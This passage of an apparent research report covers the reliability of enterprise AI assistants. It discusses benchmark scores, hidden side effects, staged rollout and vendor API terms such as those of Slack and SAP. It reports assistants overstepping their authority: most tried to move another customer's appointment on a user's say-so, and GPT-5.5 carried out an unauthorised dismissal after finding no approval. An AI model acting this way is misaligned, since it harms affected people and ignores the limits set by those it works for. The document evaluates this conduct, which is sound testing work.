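| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 81.1% | 73.8% | 89.7% | 69.1% | $62 |
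| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.3% | 70.5% | 92.1% | 69.1% | $72 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.1% | 70.6% | 91.5% | 69.7% | $5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 79.6% | 67.6% | 88.5% | 65.5% | $6 |
| Inkling Small | 78.7% | 68.5% | 92.7% | 72.1% | Not priced |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 78.6% | 67.9% | 93.9% | 69.7% | Not priced |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.0% | 68.6% | 92.7% | 63.6% | $41 |
| Nemotron Super 3 120B | 67.3% | 51.0% | 95.2% | 59.4% | $9 |
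| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 65.0% | 55.0% | 84.8% | 53.9% | Not priced |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 63.1% | 52.4% | 84.8% | 50.3% | $2 |

The best models had similar scores. In the first round, Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Claude Opus 5 by only five tasks, which could be chance, though it also led in the other two rounds. Gemini cost about a twelfth as much, at an introductory price that ends on 31 December.

Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Every model did worse on customer support, where the average was 56%, than on the benchmark as a whole. Muse Glimmer 30B ranked twelfth overall in the first round but top in customer support, with 68%. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide for a company that wants help with support cases.

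### Keeping the rules and finishing the job

Of the 555 tasks, 165 prohibit something. Across all 16 models, the assistants broke no rule in 91.2% of their attempts at these tasks, but they completed the task in only 66.8%. In 644 of the 876 failed attempts, the assistant broke no rule but left something out or did it wrongly, so avoiding forbidden actions is a poor sign of success. The assistants succeeded in 82.1% of their attempts at the other 390 tasks. This doesn't prove that rules make the work harder, because the two groups contain different tasks.

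Nemotron Super 3 120B broke the fewest rules but completed fewer than 60% of these tasks. It also made the fewest tool calls of any model, which gave it fewer chances to break a rule. Buyers should ask both how often an assistant breaks rules and how many tasks it completes.

Checking only the final records can also make an assistant seem more careful than it is. In one task, the user asks to move an appointment that belongs to another customer and insists that this is authorised. Thirteen of the 16 assistants tried to release the slot. The simulated software refused every time, so the appointment never changed, and 12 of the 13 also gave an acceptable reply. The attempts appeared only in the log of calls. They would have succeeded at a company whose permissions had a gap.

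### The limits of CRM-Agent-Bench

Salesforce sells its own AI assistants, so it has an interest in how people test them. The conflict is fairly mild, because the benchmark ranks other companies' models and its code is public. The design of the test matters more, because each model worked inside the researchers' own software, which chose a small group of tools for every turn. The results could differ in Claude or ChatGPT.

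Only 200 of the 555 tasks check the final records. The other 355 rely on the assistant's calls and reply. Even the 200 check only the fields that the task writers listed. Banerjee and colleagues demonstrated this problem by adding an unwanted $1 transfer to a correct checkout, and the checkout still passed. The researchers checked that every task has a working solution, but no independent panel of experts reviewed all the tasks.

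The models ran at a low reasoning setting, so they might do better with more time. The list also omits the Claude 5.5, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 families. Six of the models were tested with both GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 as the simulated user. Switching between the two moved average scores by at most two points but changed 7% to 14% of individual results, somewhat more than repeating the test with the same simulated user did.

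### Side effects the assistant can't see

Business software often changes records automatically in response to another change. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem that uses a developer copy of ServiceNow with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows.

In the main example, nobody may hold equipment that requires a higher security clearance than their own. The assistant assigns two items to a user whose clearance is high enough. The first assignment gives the user more than three items, so a workflow lowers the user's clearance by one level. Another workflow then takes away the equipment the user no longer qualifies for, but the assistant sees only that its requests succeeded.

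*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reran part of the benchmark with newer models. GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 40% to 55% of the tasks, but only 20% to 35% without breaking a rule. In CRM-Agent-Bench, by contrast, most failed attempts kept the rules. An assistant can't avoid a side effect it doesn't know about, so a rule against side effects is harder to keep than a known ban on a tool.

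The researchers then added software that checks each action against the rules and learns hidden side effects by experimenting in a fresh copy. The share of tasks completed within the rules rose to between 65% and 80%. For GLM-5.3 Flash, removing only the learned side effects lowered the share from 75% to 40%. These results are encouraging, but the test had only 20 tasks, so each counts for five percentage points, and all were new versions of task types that the software had already practised.

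An administrator can list the workflows that a new task or a changed renewal date triggers and describe them in a skill, so the model doesn't have to discover them. The vendor can also list a tool call's side effects in its result. In the original tests, which used models from late 2025, Gupta and colleagues found that showing Claude Sonnet 4.5 a log of every database change raised the share of tasks it completed within the rules from 4% to 30%.

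Side effects complicate the test program too. One request involving an incident in ServiceNow produced 88 log entries across four tables, so a check that allows only the requested change would fail even a correct run. Somebody should first do the job correctly by hand in the test copy and record what else changes. The program should also wait for background workflows to finish before it takes its final snapshot.

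### Following a handbook across several applications

HANDBOOK.md is closer to the sales manager's request because each task involves several applications, which the assistant uses through MCP. Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, built 65 tasks with files and simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Jira and Shopify. The assistant has 82 tools on six MCP servers and a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Each task has its own version of the handbook, so a model can't rely on rules it remembers from another. Ordinary code runs all 824 checks, 232 of them for actions the assistant shouldn't have taken.

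Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a page of current rankings, lists Claude Opus 5.5 first on HANDBOOK.md with 52.3%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 47.7%, Claude Fable 5.1 with 47.1%, Grok 4.7 with 44% and Gemini 4 Argon with 36.6%. The best score has risen quickly from 36.2% in July, but the leading model still fails nearly half the time.

In June, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 21.9% of runs, or about 46% if the researchers forgave one failed check. But the failed check often concerned an approval or a limit on the assistant's authority, so forgiving it would often be a mistake. In one task, only two named people can authorise a dismissal, and a vice-president who is neither of them orders one by email. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every run that Panavas and colleagues examined. In one run, it searched for the required authorisation, found none and went ahead anyway. Putting a handbook in the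 assistant's context window therefore doesn't replace enforcing the rules in software.

### The arithmetic of repeated success

A single successful demonstration is weak evidence that an assistant can do the same job correctly every week. If the assistant succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

In *Salesforce Gets Serious About AI Agents*, Härtfelder reports a claim by Gary Lerhaupt, a Salesforce vice-president, that approaches relying purely on a language model are about 95% reliable, while business systems need at least 99.5%. At 1,000 runs a day, that means 50 failures rather than five. The manager's Monday request would fail two or three times a year at 95% and about once every four years at 99.5%. The article gives no measurement behind either number, and Salesforce was introducing a product that combines models with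 fixed logic. If the 95% applied to each of the five tool calls in her request, rather than to the request as a whole, the request would succeed only 77% of the time.

These calculations assume that every run is independent and has the same chance of success. In practice, failures tend to cluster in particular tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 85.5% of the CRM-Agent-Bench tasks on average, and 78.2% in all three rounds. If every task were equally hard and the rounds were independent, the second figure would have been 63%. Suppose that four-fifths of a company's requests always succeed and the rest succeed half the time. The average is still 90%, but a request picked at random has about an 81% chance of succeeding five times in a row. This clustering helps the company, because it can find the unreliable requests and leave them to people.

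Failures can also cluster in time. If a vendor renames a field, all 1,000 runs that day might fail. If nothing else went wrong that year, the annual success rate would still be 99.7%, comfortably above Salesforce's target. The company should therefore set a limit on failures for each day as well as for the year.

To be 95% confident that the assistant's failure rate is below 0.5%, the firm needs about 600 independent test runs, even if none of them fail. The runs need to cover different requests, because repeating one easy request shows nothing about how the assistant handles the others.

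### Releasing the assistant in stages

For the leasing firm, a release might go like this:

1. Build a test set from real requests. The firm collects about 40 that staff have actually made, including badly worded ones, and somebody who knows the job writes down the correct final records for each. In some, the right result is no change at all, for example when no renewing company has an urgent case. A few should contain hostile text of the kind described in the section on hidden instructions. Running a known correct solution through each test first will expose any test that no assistant could pass.
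2. Run every request repeatedly from the same starting point, with the same model, application and tools that staff will use. Five runs have only a 41% chance of revealing a fault that occurs one time in ten, and 20 runs have an 88% chance. The firm should therefore repeat requests that change important records more often.
3. Try the assistant on live records with read-only access. For a few weeks it lists the tasks it would create, and staff create the right ones by hand and note the differences. This tests the assistant on the firm's real, untidy data, but it can't reveal side effects because the assistant changes nothing.
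4. Allow a small group to let the assistant make changes. It gets `create_task` and nothing else that writes, with a daily limit and a way to undo each request. Somebody checks every new task in the database at first and a random sample later. If 40 salespeople each make one request a week, the firm needs 15 weeks to observe 600 runs.
5. Decide before that stage begins what will stop it. Any change to an unrelated record, or any attempt at a forbidden action, should return the assistant to read-only access immediately. For smaller mistakes, the firm might choose a limit of two wrong tasks in any hundred. One named person needs the authority to switch the assistant off without calling a meeting.
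6. Repeat the tests whenever the model, the application, a tool description, a skill or a background workflow changes. The firm should also run a few of the tests every night, in case a vendor has changed its remote server. If it later wants the assistant to change renewal dates, that operation starts again at the first step.

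## Setting the terms and price of access

An assistant that passes all these tests can still become useless if a vendor changes its terms. Without changing any tools, the database vendor could limit the leasing firm to one search a minute, forbid the assistant's maker to keep any results, or charge for every task the assistant creates. Slack and SAP have both tightened their terms for outside software since 2025, and customers of both have had to work out which of their products still comply.

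### Five ways to control access

| Control | Legitimate purpose | How it can hold back a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Stop one customer's programs from slowing the system for everyone else | The limit makes a rival's product unusable, while the vendor's own assistant is exempt |
| Bans on copying data or training models on it | Keep deleted or private records from surviving in another company's copy | A search company can't build the index its product depends on |
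| Certification of partners | Check a product's security before it reaches customers' records | The vendor delays approval, or refuses whole categories of product |
| Fees per call, record or action | Recover the cost of heavy use | The rival pays a fee that the vendor's own assistant doesn't |
| Better access for the vendor's own assistant | Let the vendor test one assistant thoroughly and answer for its mistakes | Outside assistants get fewer operations and less information about the data |

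One clause can serve both purposes, so the vendor's stated reason is weak evidence of why the clause exists. It helps to check whether the vendor's own assistant has to obey the same rule, and whether a milder rule would have solved the problem. A cap on requests per second protects a server no matter who sends them, but server load is a less convincing reason for a cap that applies only to some companies' products, because their requests are no heavier than anyone else's.

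### Slack and the search companies

Slack, which Salesforce owns, changed its API terms on 29 May 2025. *API Terms of Service updates* (2025) allowed developers to sell apps built on the API only through the Slack Marketplace, Slack's directory of reviewed apps. The new terms also restricted how other companies may store, use and share Slack data.

At the same time, Slack (2025) cut the rate at which commercial apps outside its Marketplace can read messages to one request a minute, with at most 15 messages per reply. At that rate an app can read 21,600 messages a day, so copying a company's 5 million messages would take about 231 days. Apps that customers had built for their own use before that date kept their old limits (Slack, 2025). Slack has published conflicting notices about commercial apps that customers had already installed. One exempts them, and the other applies the new limit from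 3 March 2026 (Slack, 2025). A customer that still depends on such an app should ask Slack which is correct.

The change affected search companies such as Glean. Their products usually copy text in advance and build an index so they can rank a Slack message against an email or a contract. According to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail (2025), Glean and others could no longer index or store Slack data long term. Morgan, in *Salesforce Rivals Blocked From Using Slack Data*, adds that they must delete messages immediately after use.

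Search companies outside the Marketplace get data too slowly to build an index, and joining it doesn't solve the problem. Dust, which makes AI assistants for companies, told its customers that the Marketplace's terms prohibit bulk indexing and enterprise search.

Salesforce defended the change as a safeguard for customers' data. The concern is genuine, because an index, like any bulk copy, may not reflect later deletions and changes in permissions. Slack had already stated that developers may not use its data to train a language model, which is easy to justify because nobody can reliably remove a message from a trained model. The ban on indexing is harder to justify, because the customer chose the search company and can hold it to a contract, and Slack could have required prompt deletion and up-to-date permissions instead. Salesforce also has its own assistant, Slackbot, in Slack.

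In October 2025, Slack began a limited release of a Real-Time Search API, which lets an app search messages without first copying them all (Slack, 2025). This suits an assistant that answers one question at a time. It works less well as a substitute for an index built by the app's developer, because the developer gets only the messages that Slack's search returns.

### SAP's policy on outside assistants

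SAP sells enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which holds a company's finance, purchasing, production and staff records in one system. On 27 April 2026 it published a new API policy. SAP (2026) prohibits connecting its APIs to AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", except through routes that SAP endorses. The sales manager's assistant fits that description. The policy also bans large-scale copying outside the endorsed routes, any use for competitive analysis, and attempts to get around the rules with proxies or custom code.

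The reaction was hostile. Techzine (2026) reported from SAP's May conference that outside assistants would have to work through Joule, SAP's own assistant, using Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for passing work between assistants. Two models then process every request, which adds cost and delay, and Joule may interpret the same instruction differently on different days. Techzine also argued that SAP wouldn't need to make Joule compulsory if it were better. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) advised customers to resist and described SAP as closing its system from a position of weakness in AI.

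The first of SAP's three reasons for the policy is load. SAP (2026) says that automated AI traffic is growing several times faster than human activity, and its chief executive, Christian Klein, told ERP Today that SAP has to slow an API down when it receives "millions of calls" (*SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*). The second is security, since many MCP servers come from unvetted developers. Both problems are real, but rate limits, narrow permissions and security checks would address much of them without singling out AI.

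The third reason appears in a sponsored article on VentureBeat, where SAP argues that an assistant also absorbs the "semantic ontology", the way SAP's software relates an order to a delivery, an invoice and a ledger entry. SAP is protecting know-how that it considers its own and that competitors are the most likely to want, which is a separate concern from load or security.

The same article compares two ways of finding an employee's manager and colleagues. A standard MCP connection used 565,000 text tokens, costing about $1.70, while one that had information about what the data meant used 80,000, costing 24 cents. The difference is a good argument for SAP's tools but a poor one for a ban, because customers who pay for the tokens already have a reason to choose the cheaper option.

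SAP has applied the policy more gently than its wording suggests. At a June webinar described in *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), from the SAP user group ASUG, SAP said it had prohibited only one interface outright, ODP-RFC, which some customers used to copy data out in bulk. A patch released on 9 June blocks it, and customers can suspend the patch only until 31 December 2026. SAP promised to monitor the use of other existing connections and talk to customers before restricting any of them.

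SAP also now lets customers use other companies' MCP servers at their own risk, and sells an MCP Gateway that turns existing APIs into tools. The claim that everything must pass through Joule is out of date. *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule* (Tredger, 2026) reports that by late October SAP's technology chief, Philipp Herzig, was promising outside assistants "full interoperability" through another product, the agent gateway.

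When someone at the webinar pointed out that the policy is worded more strictly than SAP's FAQ, SAP replied that the policy sets the legal framework. A customer that relies on the FAQ should get the assurances in it written into the contract. E3 Magazine reports that DSAG, the German-speaking user group, has also called for clarification.

Customers remember a 2017 case in which a British court held that the drinks company Diageo owed SAP additional fees because people had reached SAP data through Salesforce. SAP claimed over £54 million, which Techzine reports as the sum owed, but the court left the amount to be decided later. SAP has since introduced a "digital access" fee for documents, such as orders, that outside systems create. E3 Magazine warns that these fees could rise sharply once assistants read and write on a large scale.

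### Salesforce and ServiceNow

Unlike SAP, Salesforce and ServiceNow don't block outside assistants from calling their APIs directly, according to Techzine. Salesforce has Headless 360, and ServiceNow announced its counterpart, Action Fabric, in May 2026. CustomerThink's *SAP Draws a Perimeter around Agentic AI* treats the Slack terms as the exception to Salesforce's general approach. Salesforce customers therefore have to check the terms for each product.

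Vendors can charge for access even when they permit it. PPC Land reports that Salesforce is moving its Agentforce assistants from per-user to consumption-based pricing. In *Why Salesforce Headless 360 matters*, Constellation Research expects other vendors to need income from consumption too, because people will log in less often.

### Celonis v. SAP

The main court case about such restrictions began before SAP's new policy. Celonis sells process mining software, which analyses business records to find delays and wasted work. SAP bought Signavio, a competitor of Celonis, in 2021. In March 2025 Celonis sued SAP in California, alleging that SAP had made it difficult or expensive for customers to use their own data with Celonis.

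The judge, Vince Chhabria, dismissed the antitrust claims on 30 June 2025 but let Celonis rewrite them, as Bloomberg Law reported in *SAP Wins Early US Court Decision in Celonis Antitrust Case* (2025). His ruling on the rewritten claims, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), allowed Celonis to pursue those alleging that SAP monopolises access to the data in its ERP systems, is trying to monopolise process mining, and undercuts rivals by giving Signavio away.

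At this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Chhabria shared some of SAP's doubts about whether "data access" is a separate market, but left that question to be decided on the evidence. He dismissed the claim that SAP forces customers to drop Celonis, because Celonis had admitted that customers on SAP's newest system still used its main extraction tool without trouble. SAP denies any wrongdoing and told Reuters (2025) that it would defend itself vigorously.

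US law seldom obliges a company to help a competitor, so a vendor can often defend itself by saying that it only refused to deal with one. Chhabria's order rejected that description of SAP's conduct because Celonis complains about how SAP treats its own customers. The same argument could apply outside process mining, to a dominant vendor that stops its customers from using an assistant they have chosen. *Cracks in the Data Door*, by Albertson, Ensign and Ostrau, describes the order as a sign that courts will scrutinise dominant companies that restrict access to customers' data. A small ticketing vendor could impose the same terms with much less risk because it has no monopoly to abuse.

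In May 2026 Celonis asked to expand its complaint. *Celonis V. SAP Update* (Fulmer, 2026), a lawyer's summary for software customers, reports Celonis's allegation that SAP has left only two ways to extract data. Celonis alleges that SAP has withdrawn support for one, OData, and charges so much for the other that using it can cost more than the outside product itself. At the June webinar, SAP described one form of OData extraction as valid and unrestricted. On 25 June, Chhabria let Celonis add trade-secret claims, according to *Celonis can add trade-secret claims to antitrust suit against SAP* (Wilts, 2026).

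Fulmer gave the trial date as 7 December 2026, though the new claims could have moved it. SAP has agreed that, until the case ends, it will not interfere with Celonis's extraction tool or charge customers extra for using it, according to Process Excellence Network's *SAP won’t interfere with Celonis data extractor in antitrust litigation case*.

### The EU Data Act

In Europe, the most relevant law is the Data Act, Regulation 2023/2854, which has applied since 12 September 2025. Its rules for "data processing services" cover most business software that runs in the cloud:

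- A customer can leave with no more than two months' notice. The vendor then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible.
- The customer can take the data it put in and the data its use generated, but not the vendor's trade secrets.
- The vendor must provide open interfaces for switching, free of charge and on equal terms to all customers and to the company they are moving to.
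- From 12 January 2027 the vendor can't charge for switching, including for transferring the data out. Until then it can charge only what the switch costs it.
- Several of these duties also apply when a customer uses two services side by side, although the vendor may still pass on the cost of transferring data between them.

The last rule is the most promising for assistants, because a firm that connects one to its customer database is arguably using two services side by side. But the Act was written for moving and combining data. It doesn't give an outside assistant the right to create a follow-up task, and it doesn't set a minimum number of calls per minute or cap ordinary API fees. A vendor might comply by offering a complete export, which would be of little use to a manager who needs today's renewal dates. A separate part of the Act gives users rights to data from connected machines,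 which could cover readings from the leasing firm's forklifts but not its contracts.

CISPE's *ECCO should scrutinise SAP* (2026) argues that SAP's policy may breach the Act and that security can't serve as a blanket excuse. CISPE is a trade body for cloud providers and created the ECCO observatory itself, so its opinion has no legal force. SAP's policy states that it doesn't limit any export the law requires. No court or regulator appears to have applied the Act to an AI assistant.

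European competition law hasn't settled the matter either. SAP's binding commitments to the European Commission, made in July 2026, cover support for software on customers' own machines, as Forrester's *SAP’s EU Settlement Shifts ERP Customer Leverage* explains. They don't give assistants any access. The Commission's investigation of Meta, which Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act* describes as ongoing, is more relevant because it concerns a policy of excluding rival AI assistants, but the product is WhatsApp, which few companies would call a system of record.

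### What a call would have to cost

Suppose a customer pays for 1,000 seats at $100 a month, then drops 30% of them because assistants do part of the work. The vendor's monthly income from that customer falls from $100,000 to $70,000. If the assistants make 2 million calls a month, the vendor must charge $30,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 1.5 cents a call, to make up the loss.

| Calls a month | Fee needed to stand still | Customer's total bill at 1.5 cents a call |
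|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 cents | $85,000 |
| 2 million | 1.5 cents | $100,000 |
| 4 million | 0.75 cents | $130,000 |

If calls double and the fee per call stays the same, the customer pays 30% more than it did before it dropped any seats. This fee only replaces revenue from the lost seats and doesn't cover the cost of running the servers. If each call also costs the vendor 0.2 cents to serve, the vendor must charge 1.7 cents a call at 2 million calls and 0.95 cents at 4 million. Two million calls over a 30-day month average less than one a second, which is a modest load, although working hours would be busier.

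The customer can't easily control the number of calls, because the model decides how many to make and the vendor designs the tools. The sales manager's request requires four calls to the customer database, one to search and three to create tasks, which would cost 6 cents. If the search returned only identifiers, the assistant would have to look up all 14 companies separately, and the request would take 18 calls and cost 27 cents. A vendor that charges by the call therefore earns more when its tools are poorly designed, or when the model makes mistakes and retries.

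A fee per record has a similar problem, since an assistant often reads far more than it needs. A fee per completed action, such as creating a task, is easier to predict because the manager knows she wants three tasks. But reading would still be free, so the vendor would need a rate limit to stop an assistant from reading thousands of records.

Published prices don't match any of these fees exactly. Salesforce launched Agentforce at $2 a conversation in 2024 and added a price of 10 cents an action in May 2025. Those prices cover work by Salesforce's own assistants, not just access. At 10 cents each, 2 million actions would cost $200,000, twice the customer's original bill. Forrester reported in May that SAP's A2A connections were free without a cap and that Joule Studio, SAP's program for building assistants, was free until 31 December 2026. SAP had published no prices for 2027. The MCP Gateway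 comes with the Enhanced and Premium editions of SAP's integration software, and Techzine expected a charge per call as well.

### Terms to check before signing

Forrester advises SAP's customers to get four things in writing: protection for existing connections, a definition of fair use, prices for 2027, and a commitment on how quickly SAP will publish missing APIs. With any vendor, a customer should check these terms:

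- **Permitted assistants and routes.** The contract should name the ways an outside assistant may connect and require long notice, perhaps 12 months, before the vendor closes one.
- **Documents that can change.** SAP's API policy forms part of its product documentation. The customer should find out whether a new version of such a document can alter its rights in the middle of the contract.
- **Limits in numbers.** Forrester found no threshold for "large-scale" extraction in SAP's policy. A customer needs a figure for calls per minute and records per day, and should know what happens when an assistant reaches it.
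- **The unit of charge.** The contract should say whether failed calls, retries and extra pages of results count.
- **A ceiling on the bill.** This should include the price after any free period, a warning before the limit, and a choice between paying more and stopping.
- **Storage and training.** The terms should say whether the assistant's maker may keep results or build an index, for how long, and whether anyone, including the vendor, may train a model on the data.
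- **Equal treatment.** The customer can ask for a list of operations, limits and fees that differ between the vendor's own assistant and others.
- **Leaving.** The contract should give the format, time and cost of a full export, including the history of changes that assistants made.

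## Judging the effect on established software companies

A vendor can impose unpopular terms only while its customers find it hard to leave. Outside assistants may change how hard it is to leave, and people disagree about whether they weaken or strengthen established vendors. Parker Harris, who co-founded Salesforce, asked in March 2026, "Why should you ever log into Salesforce again?" As VentureBeat explains, Salesforce is betting that customers will keep paying even after they stop logging in. It is less certain that they will keep paying as much.

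### The case against the incumbents

When a sales manager opens her customer database every morning, its vendor can show her new features, and she is reluctant to switch because she would dislike learning another product. If she opens Claude or ChatGPT instead, the assistant's maker sees her whole request, while the database vendor sees only the few calls the assistant makes. She may then not care which database the assistant uses.

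The vendor would then be selling little more than storage. The commentary *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian, 2026) rejects this view, in which Salesforce becomes a "passive database" that assistants occasionally query and the AI companies capture the value. Connectors could also make it easier for customers to switch vendors. If another vendor's MCP server replaces the current one, staff can keep typing the same requests into the same assistant.

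The number of seats could fall too. *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* (Sunil, 2026) reports analysts' fear that companies will employ fewer people because of AI and that vendors who charge per user will lose revenue. This problem is partly separate from open access. If the leasing firm cuts its sales staff from 40 to 30, it needs ten fewer seats whether or not the database has an MCP server. Open access adds to the loss only if the remaining staff can manage without seats. With Salesforce, the manager still needs her own login even if she never uses the interface again, but her firm has a good reason to ask for a cheaper one.

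Several people who make parts of this argument stand to gain from it. Bill McDermott, ServiceNow's chief executive, told investors in October that older customer databases were built for sales teams and that customers are replacing them outright, according to 金融界's *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call. ServiceNow sells a competing product. Investors who bet against software shares profited as the fear spread, and AI companies would benefit if their assistants became the place where people work.

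### The case for the incumbents

Contrary to the critics, Henriques argues that the models are becoming interchangeable and the data is becoming more valuable. An assistant working on a sale still needs somewhere to look up the buyer, record the conversation and store the contract. The commentary quotes analysts at the bank Wells Fargo: "lower cost of intelligence increases value of incumbent data".

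The weak point is that the data belongs to the customer, who can usually export it. Henriques also argues, correctly, that nobody would want to keep customer records inside a language model, but the more serious threat is a cheaper database behind the same assistant.

Permissions and business rules are harder to move than data. The leasing firm could copy its contracts to a new database in an afternoon. It would take much longer to recreate the rules about who may see which region and which discounts need a director's approval, especially if nobody has written them down. The history of who changed a renewal date might survive only as a file that the new system can't use.

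Salesforce makes this argument about its own assistant plugins. On 2 December it announced one for ChatGPT, after similar ones for Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Desiree Motamedi, its chief product marketing officer, said that customers' existing permissions, workflows and controls carry over to the plugins (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*).

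Assistants might also lead customers to use the software more. A manager who used to check renewals once a month may ask an assistant about them every week, and a vendor that charges for usage can earn money each time. Openness may also attract developers. VentureBeat reported in April that Salesforce's marketplace had 10,000 Salesforce apps, more than 2,600 Slack apps and over 1,000 assistants, tools and MCP servers, and that the company had added a $50 million fund for developers. Every add-on a customer relies on is another reason to stay with the vendor. But Constellation Research expects other vendors to copy Salesforce's approach, and if most do, openness will no longer set any vendor apart.

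### What it costs to leave

Both arguments depend on switching costs, which are everything a customer has to spend to change vendors, including staff time. Suppose the leasing firm pays $60,000 a year for its customer database and a rival offers an equivalent one for $40,000. Switching would save the firm $60,000 in fees over three years.

| Cost of moving | Without AI | With a connected assistant | With AI help to rebuild the rules | With both |
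|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferring and matching records | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Rebuilding rules, permissions and links | $40,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Training and lost time | $30,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $80,000 | $55,000 | $65,000 | $40,000 |

Without AI, the move costs more than it saves. With a connected assistant, which lowers the training cost, the firm would come out $5,000 ahead, hardly enough to justify the risk. If AI that writes software also made rebuilding cheaper, the firm would gain $20,000 in total. Only the training savings come from open access, because AI that writes software would exist even if vendors had never built a connector.

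The vendor can still keep the customer by cutting its price. If switching costs $80,000, the vendor can charge up to about $66,700 a year before the customer would save money over three years by leaving. If switching costs $40,000, that limit falls 20%, to about $53,300. So a vendor can lose a good deal of income without losing any customers.

A common standard also makes it easier for customers to change assistants. If the leasing firm moves from Claude to ChatGPT, it has to reconnect its accounts, move any saved skills and repeat its tests, but its contracts and approval rules stay where they are. For now, changing assistants is probably much easier than changing databases. That limits how much the assistants' makers can charge for standing between the vendor and its customer, unless they make switching harder with skills and stored memories that work in only one assistant.

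Economists would expect the scarcer of two products used together to command the better price. Optimists about established software companies assume that the scarcer product is the system of record, while pessimists assume it is the assistant. If customers can replace both fairly easily, they may keep most of the benefit through lower prices.

Vendors don't want to give up the customer relationship in the meantime. McDermott told Fortune (2026) that ServiceNow had become the "agentic front door to the enterprise". Yet in October ServiceNow announced a ChatGPT plugin and a wider partnership with Google, in which Google's Gemini Enterprise handles the conversation and ServiceNow carries out the work behind it. In that partnership, the front door seems to be Google's product. ServiceNow also sells its own assistant for employees, so it is preparing for customers to use either its assistant or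 another company's.

### What share prices can show

Investors found the pessimistic case convincing in early 2026. The S&P 500 software and services index fell by more than 26% from late January to its low in April, a fall traders called the "SaaSpocalypse", after SaaS (software sold as an online service). By 6 October, the index was up 5% for the year (Jose, 2026, *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*).

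The fall is weak evidence about the effect of connectors. Jose reports that the main fear was that companies would use AI to build their own applications more cheaply, which they can try whether or not their vendors have MCP servers. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management also focuses on AI in general. He expects the real test in the second half of 2027, when more data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat.

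ServiceNow's shares show how many other things can move a price:

- By late January they had fallen 40% in a year despite strong results. Kahn (2026) attributed this to their high valuation, since they traded at more than twice Salesforce's price relative to earnings. Bloomberg's *ServiceNow Strong Results Overshadowed by AI Disruption Fear* (2026) stressed worries about AI.
- In April they had what was then their worst day ever. ServiceNow had just raised its forecast for AI sales by half, as Fortune (2026) reported, but the war in the Middle East had delayed several large deals. Without the delays, subscription revenue would have grown almost one percentage point faster than the reported 22%, according to Bloomberg's *ServiceNow Stock Has Worst Day Ever on Disappointing Sales* (2026).
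- On 29 October they fell by more than 24%. 钛媒体's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌*, a Chinese news report, cites lower interest income, debt from buying the security company Armis, and a forecast of slower growth in contracted revenue.

The sector's recovery is just as hard to interpret. Among 49 software companies, the median share price rose 45% between the end of June and early October, but expected profits rose only 8%. Most of the gain came from investors paying more for each dollar of expected profit, according to 中财网's *AI驱动软件股估值修复 基础设施与网络安全领涨* (2026), which summarises an analyst's report.

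Some of that money had been invested in chip makers. Bleeker (2026), in *Software Stocks Soar in Rotational Trade*, describes a day in August when Monday.com rose 7% and HubSpot 6% as AI hardware shares fell sharply. 财联社's *美股软件板块也将迎来“业绩大考” 夏季狂飙能否延续？* (2026) adds that many investors had spent the year buying chip shares and betting against software, then reversed both bets. It also mentions unconfirmed reports that the investment firm Silver Lake wanted to buy Workday, which sells personnel and finance software.

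Salesforce launched Headless 360 in April, the same month share prices hit their low. A before-and-after comparison would therefore make openness look like the cause of a recovery that much of the sector shared. Share prices show what investors feared and how quickly they changed their minds, but they aren't enough to determine who was right about connectors.

### What the companies' accounts show

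Company results are better evidence because they show what customers paid. The latest quarterly results for Salesforce and ServiceNow are below. "Contracted revenue" means sales that customers have committed to but the company hasn't yet recorded as revenue.

| | Salesforce, August to October 2026 | ServiceNow, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.63 billion, up 13% | $4.11 billion, up 20.5% |
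| Contracted revenue due within 12 months | $33.6 billion, up 14% | $13.65 billion, up 20.5% |
| Forecast growth of that figure next quarter | 9% | 18.5% |
| Net income | $2.03 billion, down 2.5% | $277 million, down 45% |
| Operating margin | 22.8%, up from 21.3% | 9.5%, down from 17% |
| Share price afterwards | Down more than 10% after hours | Down more than 24% the next day |

Neither company's revenue is collapsing, but Salesforce's 13% growth includes revenue from Informatica, a data management company it bought in November 2025. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) puts Informatica's contribution at $470 million. Without it, revenue grew by between 8% and 9%, close to the 9% that Salesforce (2025) reported for the same quarter a year earlier. So there is no sign yet that assistants are driving customers away or raising overall growth.

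The same purchase, of Informatica, makes the forecast look worse than it is. Salesforce expects revenue to grow by 8% to 10% next quarter. That rate is lower partly because Informatica's revenue will also be included for most of the year-earlier quarter. But analysts could allow for this, and they still expected more. Salesforce has also bought or agreed to buy Fin, Braze and Cresta this year for about $12 billion in total, and their revenue will make it harder to see how the older products are doing.

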